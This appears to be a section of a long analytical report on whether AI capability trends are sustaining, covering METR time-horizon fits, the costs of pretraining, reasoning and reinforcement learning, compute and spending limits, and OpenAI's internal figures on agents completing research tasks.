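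On 29 November 2026, the forum user ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a test of how much the human completion times matter. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR sets the length of a task to the average time of the people who completed it, then treats that figure as exact. The method ignores people who tried and failed. For tasks that nobody completed, METR used an estimate. ErnestScribbler calculated how this uncertainty affects the time horizons, using code that was written almost entirely by AI and is now public.

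| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
| Any variation tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The doubling time is steadier because it doesn't change if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. If they were all twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. Witkin's objection to the sample is therefore a serious problem for judging whether a model can do a day's work, but much less of one for judging whether progress has slowed.

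The exception would be if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Suppose the recorded times were right for easy tasks but half as long as they should be for the hardest. Tenfold growth a year for two years is about 6.6 doublings, and the correction would add one more, cutting the doubling time from 3.6 months to 3.1. Progress would then have been faster than METR reports, or slower if the error ran the other way.

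### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential curve. They used the 15 models in METR's original data that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

Ge and colleagues began with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. It is steepest at its inflection point, at half the ceiling's height. METR had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

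Their second model offers a reason for the shape. It multiplies two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component represents what pretraining and ordinary later training provide. The reasoning component counts as zero for models without reasoning. Each component follows its own logistic curve over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the components multiply, reasoning adds more to a strong base than to a weak one.

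In this model, growth can look exponential even as each part levels off, because reasoning drives further growth once base capability begins to flatten. The fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. A third technology could keep the product of these capabilities growing, but the model includes only two. On this view, as on the sceptics', extending METR's line means predicting that another breakthrough will arrive in time to sustain growth.

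Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, where smaller means a closer fit. Its square root is a curve's typical miss, which must be in minutes given the size of the horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible (spline) curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
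| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These numbers are weak evidence for a plateau, as the paper mostly acknowledges. It tested every curve on the same AI models used to fit it, and its two-part model has more adjustable constants than an exponential. The measure of error matters even more. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Measured in minutes, the error depends almost entirely on the last few models, and GPT-2 barely counts because its horizon was only a few seconds. METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimize that error, so Ge and colleagues describe the comparison as unfair. They claim only that a plateau is a plausible alternative.

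### Checking the forecast against later models

The single logistic curve has already failed, because a newer model has exceeded its ceiling. That ceiling is twice the curve's value on 6 June 2025. METR's horizon was 92 minutes for o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve should pass through roughly 100 minutes in early June and never go above about 3 hours 20 minutes. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

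One noisy estimate above the ceiling would be weak evidence against it, and Opus 4.6 is a better test. Its horizon comes from the later suite, which had raised GPT-5's value by about a third, so the ceiling should rise to a little under four and a half hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was 5 hours, which is still above the adjusted ceiling. Mythos had a higher horizon still.

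The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that. Doubling GPT-5's 137 minutes every seven months would put both forecasts near 4 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 was at about three times that, so both forecasts predicted too little progress.

Its base component also looks doubtful. A logistic curve keeps flattening after its inflection point, but OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

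The period after July matters most, but there are only a few months of data from it so far. METR's November update still shows exponential growth in some capabilities, and Epoch AI's November figures still show a gain of 14 points a year. Both are evidence against a plateau that began in the summer, though such a short stretch of data could easily miss the start of one.

The fitted dates provide a firmer test. Each component had reached at least half its ceiling by June 2026, so neither can more than double after that, and the horizon can't more than quadruple. If the forecast for that month was 6 or 7 hours, as the same rough calculation suggests, the final ceiling is below about 28 hours on the original suite. Allowing for the change of suite, a measured 50% horizon of more than about 40 hours would rule out this version of the model, though Ge and colleagues could then fit new curves with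 a later inflection and a higher ceiling. According to Naam, Todd has estimated that the most powerful available models can already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but Todd converted this figure from scores on Anthropic's index, so it is an extrapolation of the trend in dispute.

### Whether the data could reveal a plateau in advance

That freedom to refit is a general problem, and it affects both sides. The growth rate of a quantity y on a logistic curve with ceiling K is:

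growth rate = r × (1 − y / K)

Here r is the initial growth rate, when y is tiny compared with the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, y still grows at 90% of that rate. The next table shows how this would affect a time horizon that initially doubled every 3.6 months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth compared with the start | Current doubling time | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
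| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 months | 11 months |
| 25% | 75% | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months | reached |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months | passed |

When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.0. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times alone could shift the estimate by nearly that much. Yet within a year the horizon would reach half its ceiling and its growth rate would have halved, so a forecaster who waited for clear evidence of slowing would get very little warning.

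The calculation gives no reason to expect a plateau soon, either. Data from the early part of a logistic curve fit almost any ceiling, including one too high to matter in practice. If 16 hours were a tenth of the ceiling, the ceiling would be 160 hours, or four working weeks, and if it were a thousandth, the ceiling would be about eight years of full-time work. The measurements available in mid-2026 could not distinguish these cases.

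A halt would be much easier to recognise. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI's frontier never went more than 15 weeks without a new record, although some records beat the previous one by too little to mean much. A year without a clear record would be hard to explain as noise, whatever one thinks of the scale. Earlier warning would have to come from tracking what produces the gains, such as how much computing power developers can still afford to add.

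## Whether the gains come from spending more, and how long spending can grow

A developer can improve a model by pretraining it on more data with more compute, giving it more reinforcement learning, letting it write longer answers, or finding algorithms that do more with the same compute. If most of the recent gains came from better algorithms, progress could continue on a fixed budget. If they came from spending, progress will slow once companies can't raise their budgets as quickly.

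Outsiders can't divide the gains precisely among their sources, because developers rarely publish what they spend on each stage. The sources also depend on each other. For example, reinforcement learning trains a model to use a long answer well, so the gains from long answers can't be attributed to length or training alone.

### Pretraining at OpenAI

Jakub Pachocki's essay of November 2026 is about perplexity, but its figures are all below 1, so they can't be perplexities in the ordinary sense. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with complete certainty, so no model can score lower. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reported the logarithm, or loss, which has a minimum of 0. It didn't give the base of the logarithm, but researchers normally use natural logarithms, which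 would give these perplexities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is usually more predictable than prose, which probably helps explain why these losses are so far below the 1.97 calculated for Chinchilla.

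The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and has since fallen by another 0.15. Most of that later drop came within a year, since GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 in December 2025. Even during the stall, in early 2025, a much larger pretraining run could still lower the loss. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. But OpenAI chose not to build GPT-5 with a much larger run.

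OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. It hasn't said how much came from research and how much from compute, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the recent gain came from bigger runs.

The flat stretch in the chart may also be partly an illusion. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer packed 5% more code into each token, a loss of 0.90 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale, and the chart would hide a real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, suspects that the chart's whole shape is an artefact of measurement, but thezvi doubts this.

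Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and agree on a level they won't go beyond until they can better understand and monitor their models. He hasn't proposed a number for the first limit. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same test text and tokenizer, but most developers can't do that. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that those developers may need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction error over a fixed amount of text, regardless of how a tokenizer divides it.

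Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. thezvi questions how closely perplexity tracks ability. OpenAI's models got much better at mathematics around a log-perplexity of 0.76, but many other things were improving at the same time, so lower perplexity may not have caused the improvement. Perplexity seems useful for judging whether pretraining has stalled, but a poor guide to overall progress because it doesn't capture what reasoning adds.

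### What longer answers bought

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that most of the gains from reasoning models came from paying for longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

He plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens it wrote and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points. He used this trend to estimate what the model would score if it wrote only as much as the older model. He credited the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

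| Benchmark | Points from reinforcement learning | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a US mathematics contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer answers. They compared the older model with the reasoning model with its thinking switched off. But the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so Ord thinks some of the gain they attributed to reinforcement learning came from longer answers.

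Ord's percentages are limited evidence of what caused the gains. The older model hadn't been trained to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so it probably couldn't have done so. Without that training, most of the gain credited to longer answers would presumably disappear. His results also come from a single pair of models. His argument about cost holds up better. He estimates that the early reinforcement learning added about 1% to the one-off cost of training, while getting the best results could multiply the cost of every answer by 30.

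### The returns on reinforcement learning

In his next essay, Ord examines what happens when developers add much more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest. One showed the score rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other showed it rising with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covered about a 100-fold range of compute.

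A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate, showing scores on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

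Reinforcement learning was good value at first because developers were using so little of it. The table shows how the total cost of a training run changes as reinforcement learning grows and pretraining stays the same size.

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
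| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that only one more tenfold increase would be cheap.

He also estimated how much inference and reinforcement learning compute would have to grow to match the benefit of the hundredfold jump in pretraining compute between two early GPT generations. Earlier research suggested that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, its compute would have to grow a millionfold. Scaling up Grok 4's whole training run by that much would take a million data centres, each as big as the 200,000-chip one that trained it, and five years' worth of the world's electricity.

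That conclusion depends on two rough conversions. It also assumes that developers will keep using reinforcement learning as inefficiently as they did in 2024, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes. It cites experiments in which one training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. If a better method doubled the slope of Ord's line for o1, reinforcement learning would match inference, and the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI has achieved this. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget.

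### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI largely accepts Ord's point that reinforcement learning works by letting models produce longer answers, but doubts that the cost will stay high. Once a strong model can solve a problem, developers can train a smaller one to imitate its reasoning, a technique called distillation. They can also teach models to reason more concisely and use newer chips that do more work for the same money.

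Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost was still about a third as much, equivalent to a roughly fivefold fall per year. At a tenfold annual fall, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

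Epoch AI warns that the decline in cost may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score.

This is a good reply to the claim that longer answers are a lasting burden, at least for anyone who can wait a year. But it doesn't address Ord's argument about the frontier. If each new ability costs ten times as much at launch as the last one did, the newest abilities will keep getting more expensive even as the old ones become cheap.

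### What an agent costs per hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also looked at whether METR's time horizons have grown because developers spend more on each task. He divided an agent's cost for a task by the time the task would take a person, so an agent that spends $20 on a two-hour job costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

He read the costs from a METR chart that showed how far each model's horizon rose as it used more tokens. At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. But the hourly cost rose steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task therefore cost roughly $10 and a two-hour task $240, about 25 times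 as much for a task less than three times as long. The model would also fail at about half of the two-hour tasks.

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and Ord considers this moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending. The small number of models limits this evidence. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. If so, GPT-5 would have cost well below the human price even on two-hour tasks.

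*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that rising cost per task is a concern when it brings AI closer to the price of human labour, but not when it comes from longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. If a model takes on tasks that are twice as long at twice the price, its cost relative to a human stays the same, and developers could repeat that gain many times. According to the post, most of the gains in 2025 were probably repeatable, with exceptions such as the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

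The distinction is useful, but the post illustrates it with invented data. Ord's cost per hour already adjusts for the length of the task, and it still rises with the horizon for the few models he had data for. One commenter says real work may be less favourable to AI than benchmarks, because an agent without an experienced engineer's knowledge of the project will try many more wrong approaches.

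In September 2026, OpenAI showed how much a developer may be willing to spend on one result. About 10,000 agents running an internal model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They produced a proof that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the run used about 130 billion output tokens. An outside estimate puts the price for a customer at between several million and about ten million dollars, with a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was nearer one million. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof at the time.

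A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis for which its model wrote about 31 million tokens, some 4,000 times fewer than the 130 billion used on the Navier–Stokes problem. This suggests that striking results don't always need enormous amounts of inference, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's model was more efficient, because the problems and models were different. Showing that spending was responsible for the Navier–Stokes result would require giving an older model the same 130 billion tokens, and it isn't clear that the older model could have solved the problem.

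### Why price per token and price per task diverge

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, so the price per token alone can mislead people in either direction. If the price per token halves but a new model writes ten times as much, the task costs five times as much. In the FrontierMath example, the newer model cost more per token but used so many fewer tokens that the total cost fell.

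Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold on AIME. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

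*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu tracked list prices per token and adjusted them for each model's ability, estimated from 64 benchmarks. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Companies hardly changed the prices of existing models, and the average list price rose slightly. The adjusted price fell because companies sold more capable models at similar prices.

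| What the price measures | Study | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Zhu | Falls 7% |
| A token, adjusted for the model's ability | Zhu | Falls about 40% |
| A fixed score on GPQA Diamond, among the best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls about 81% (5.3-fold) |
| A benchmark run with the record-holding model | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

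The studies' results differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues focus on the best deals available, while Zhu averages over all the benchmarked models on sale. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model in roughly the top quarter of ability, the price per token fell about 57% a year, or 2.3-fold. The results also depend on the period studied. In Zhu's main estimate, the whole decline came in 2025 and the price didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the data are too noisy to rule out a modest decline.

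Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't establish that it fell. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and Zhu had to assume they applied to earlier months. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and says the new data can't test it.

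### Better algorithms and bigger bills

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate better algorithms from other reasons for falling prices. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models but 4.6-fold among open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the price of running open-weight models near cost, so the researchers treat the difference as a sign of falling profit margins on other models. After adjusting the open-weight figure for hardware costs falling by 30% a year, they attribute the remaining decline, about 3.2-fold a year, to algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data.

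The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. It measures how much cheaper a fixed level of ability became, not how much algorithmic improvements raised the best scores. To examine the second question, Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose before and after adjusting for the cost of each benchmark run. Among the best-value models, the adjustment reduced the pace on GPQA Diamond by 48%, on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) by 19%, and on AIME by 15%.

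Ord's finding that longer answers accounted for 92% of the gain on the same AIME benchmark seems to conflict with these results, but he studied the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while Gundlach and colleagues studied the whole market over 19 months. The first reasoning models may have got most of their improvement from using extra tokens, and developers then quickly made that improvement cheaper. In one comparison on AIME, a model costing $0.10 per benchmark run matched the result of a $1.00 model from about three months before. This supports Epoch AI's view that the extra cost is temporary, at least in mathematics.

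The GPQA result gives Ord more support, but the 48% figure is less reliable for frontier models. When Gundlach and colleagues included only the seven models that had set records on GPQA, adjusting for cost made no difference to the pace of progress. There were so few models, and their costs mostly rose over time, so the method can't reliably separate the effect of spending from the effect of time. Still, the evidence suggests that higher spending on answers explains a large part of progress on some tests and a small part on others.

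### Chips, money, text and power

Chips already limited pretraining in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving customers, and by one estimate inference took 44% of its compute. Longer answers worsen the shortage because they take more chips to serve, which leaves fewer for training.

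Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times as much capacity each year, which You thought was unrealistic. He considered one every three years possible, which would require nearly fivefold growth a year. Training compute has been growing about that fast, but the computing power of new chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the largest training run's share of the world's AI compute would double every year. A share that started at 5% would reach 80% after four years, and a year later the largest run would need more than the entire supply.

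Money would become a problem at around the same time. If hardware costs fall by 30% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, increasing compute fivefold a year requires spending to grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $15 billion four years later. OpenAI argues, as quoted by a participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, that stronger models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. That could work if the value of the models grows as fast as spending, but the AI100 panel found that AI was not yet covering its costs.

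The supply of text is a less immediate limit than it seemed in 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, or 11 times as much after three years. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026 despite the shortage. The company may have got around it with synthetic data, better algorithms or larger models, but it hasn't explained which mattered most.

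Power would matter most if developers relied on reinforcement learning alone for further progress, as Ord's example of the world's electricity shows. But that example describes a millionfold increase, far more than anyone plans for the next few years. A lack of chips or money would probably stop developers long before they came close to it.

None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. Suppose growth in compute dropped from fivefold to twofold a year, and that progress depends on the logarithm of compute. The contribution from compute would then fall to 43% of its old rate. The estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* leaves 20% to 40% of progress for larger runs and data. If all of that grows with compute, METR's time horizons would slow from their doubling time of 3.6 months as follows:

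| Share of progress that depends on compute | Doubling time after the slowdown | Time for horizons to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 months | 13.5 months |
| 40% | 4.7 months | 15.5 months |
| 100% | 8.4 months | 28 months |

The last row may be more realistic than it looks. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would also slow the discovery of better methods. But a company short of chips could shift some of them from serving customers to research.

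### Forecasts for 2027

In the same discussion thread, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected at least one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and possibly two, before it became too expensive. He also expected new data centres to provide a lump of extra compute. After that, he thought, scaling might matter about half as much as before. He added that METR's horizons might keep rising even if his argument was right, because they measure what models can do regardless of cost.

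*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a similar slowdown, but METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic before late 2027. Pachocki thinks the pace could even increase, because AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics.

Ord's forecast looks somewhat weaker than when he made it, because he based it partly on the premise that pretraining scaling had stalled. If OpenAI's chart is right, pretraining is contributing to progress again, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to provide as much of it. But part of the improvement came from spending more on compute, and OpenAI can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate indefinitely. A slowdown starting in 2027 is still plausible, though there is little evidence for that exact year.

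## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work

Most of the gains described so far are on checkable tasks, which suit both reinforcement learning and benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Ordinary jobs include a lot of that work, such as deciding whether a plan is sensible, which a manager can't check by running a program.

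METR has listed several ways the tasks in its original study differ from real ones, and Witkin relies on that list when he criticizes METR's chart. A program scores every task, so the solution needs a fixed format and the agent rarely has to judge what is worth doing. The agent doesn't work with or against anyone else, and it seldom has to use a limited resource efficiently. Mistakes are penalized in few tasks, whereas an agent that sends a client the wrong invoice in an office can't start again from a clean copy.

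Models could therefore double their time horizons without becoming much more useful at work. Until recently it was hard to tell whether this was happening, but AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks their own employees give them.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the most detailed figures. It estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

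Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for three broad categories between August and October, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds rates for two of the narrower categories.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
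|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

Code for serving models comes last, well behind communication, even though developers have trained models heavily on programming and no program can decide whether a message was clear. Being checkable is therefore not all that matters. Length may explain part of the low ranking, because looking at a training run is probably a much shorter job than changing the serving code. That code also has to work with a large private code base and run fast on many chips, which is harder than passing a test. And people may accept a routine status update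 more readily than code that customers depend on.

OpenAI described its method in September, in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

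METR times people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates task lengths, so OpenAI's lengths are probably less accurate. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter more, because it removes some of the work that is hardest to check, where sceptics expect agents to be weakest. The success rate across everything researchers delegate could therefore be lower than 46%.

OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If half of the tasks researchers gave agents were monitoring and half were serving code, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table. If four-fifths were monitoring, success would rise to 68% with no change in the model.

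Changes in the tasks researchers gave agents may have affected success rates. OpenAI found that between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work agents do best, which would raise success rates. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower them. The two effects could roughly cancel out, or either could be larger.

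In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, a system can meet it while completing only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded.

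### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from these data that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

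For comparison, Naam used his rule of thumb for the ECI to convert the models' general capability scores into METR time horizons. The converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress, overestimated the real horizons more than a hundredfold.

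Part of the gap may arise because the two sides are timing different people. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher might then take one of METR's testers 160 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. But this correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the project, not for skilled programmers in general.

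The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation, more than twice the four-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agents in October may have been better than Mythos, but the conversion also adds some uncertainty.

Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but denies that horizons at work are doubling nearly that fast. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This may be the stronger part of his case, because timing experts instead of newcomers would shift every horizon by about the same factor and so can't explain a difference in growth.

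In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to progress incredibly rapidly by the standards of nearly any other technology. He doubts that it will enter runaway self-improvement, which he thinks would need a feedback loop five to ten times as strong as the present one just to sustain itself. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

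### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

OpenAI's figures can support Naam or the people he criticises, depending on which success rate one chooses. As a rough illustration, suppose that every task in the shorter group would take a person 2 hours 50 minutes and every task in the longer group 5 hours 40 minutes, the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale. One can then draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

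| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon, from the curve | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

An optimist could cite the 50% horizon, which grew 2.6-fold in seven months, only slightly slower than on benchmarks, but Naam could cite the 80% horizon, which barely grew. The two grew at different rates because agents improved more on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a similar pattern on METR's tasks, with a record 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one.

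The 80% figures in the table are very sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit it. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. If it had been 37%, the horizon would be under 10 minutes and would seem to have shrunk since March. With the same changes, the 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes.

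A different curve might have no 80% horizon. If agents failed at 40% of tasks, even very short ones, and made errors at a constant rate on the rest, the curve would also fit both of October's success rates, but the agents would never succeed more than 60% of the time.

Naam's estimates should be more reliable than this illustration, because OpenAI's monthly data cover more than two groups of tasks. But any estimate of an 80% horizon is sensitive to the treatment of faulty tasks, which make up a larger share of failures when failures are rare. In the illustration, excluding a tenth of October's tasks as impossible for anyone would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26.

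None of these changes brings the horizon close to nine hours, so Naam is probably right that it is far shorter than the benchmarks suggest, at least before any correction for expert speed. His claim about growth is less secure, because a few months of data on a quantity this sensitive can't reliably distinguish a horizon that doubles every six months from one that hardly grows.

### What it costs to check the work

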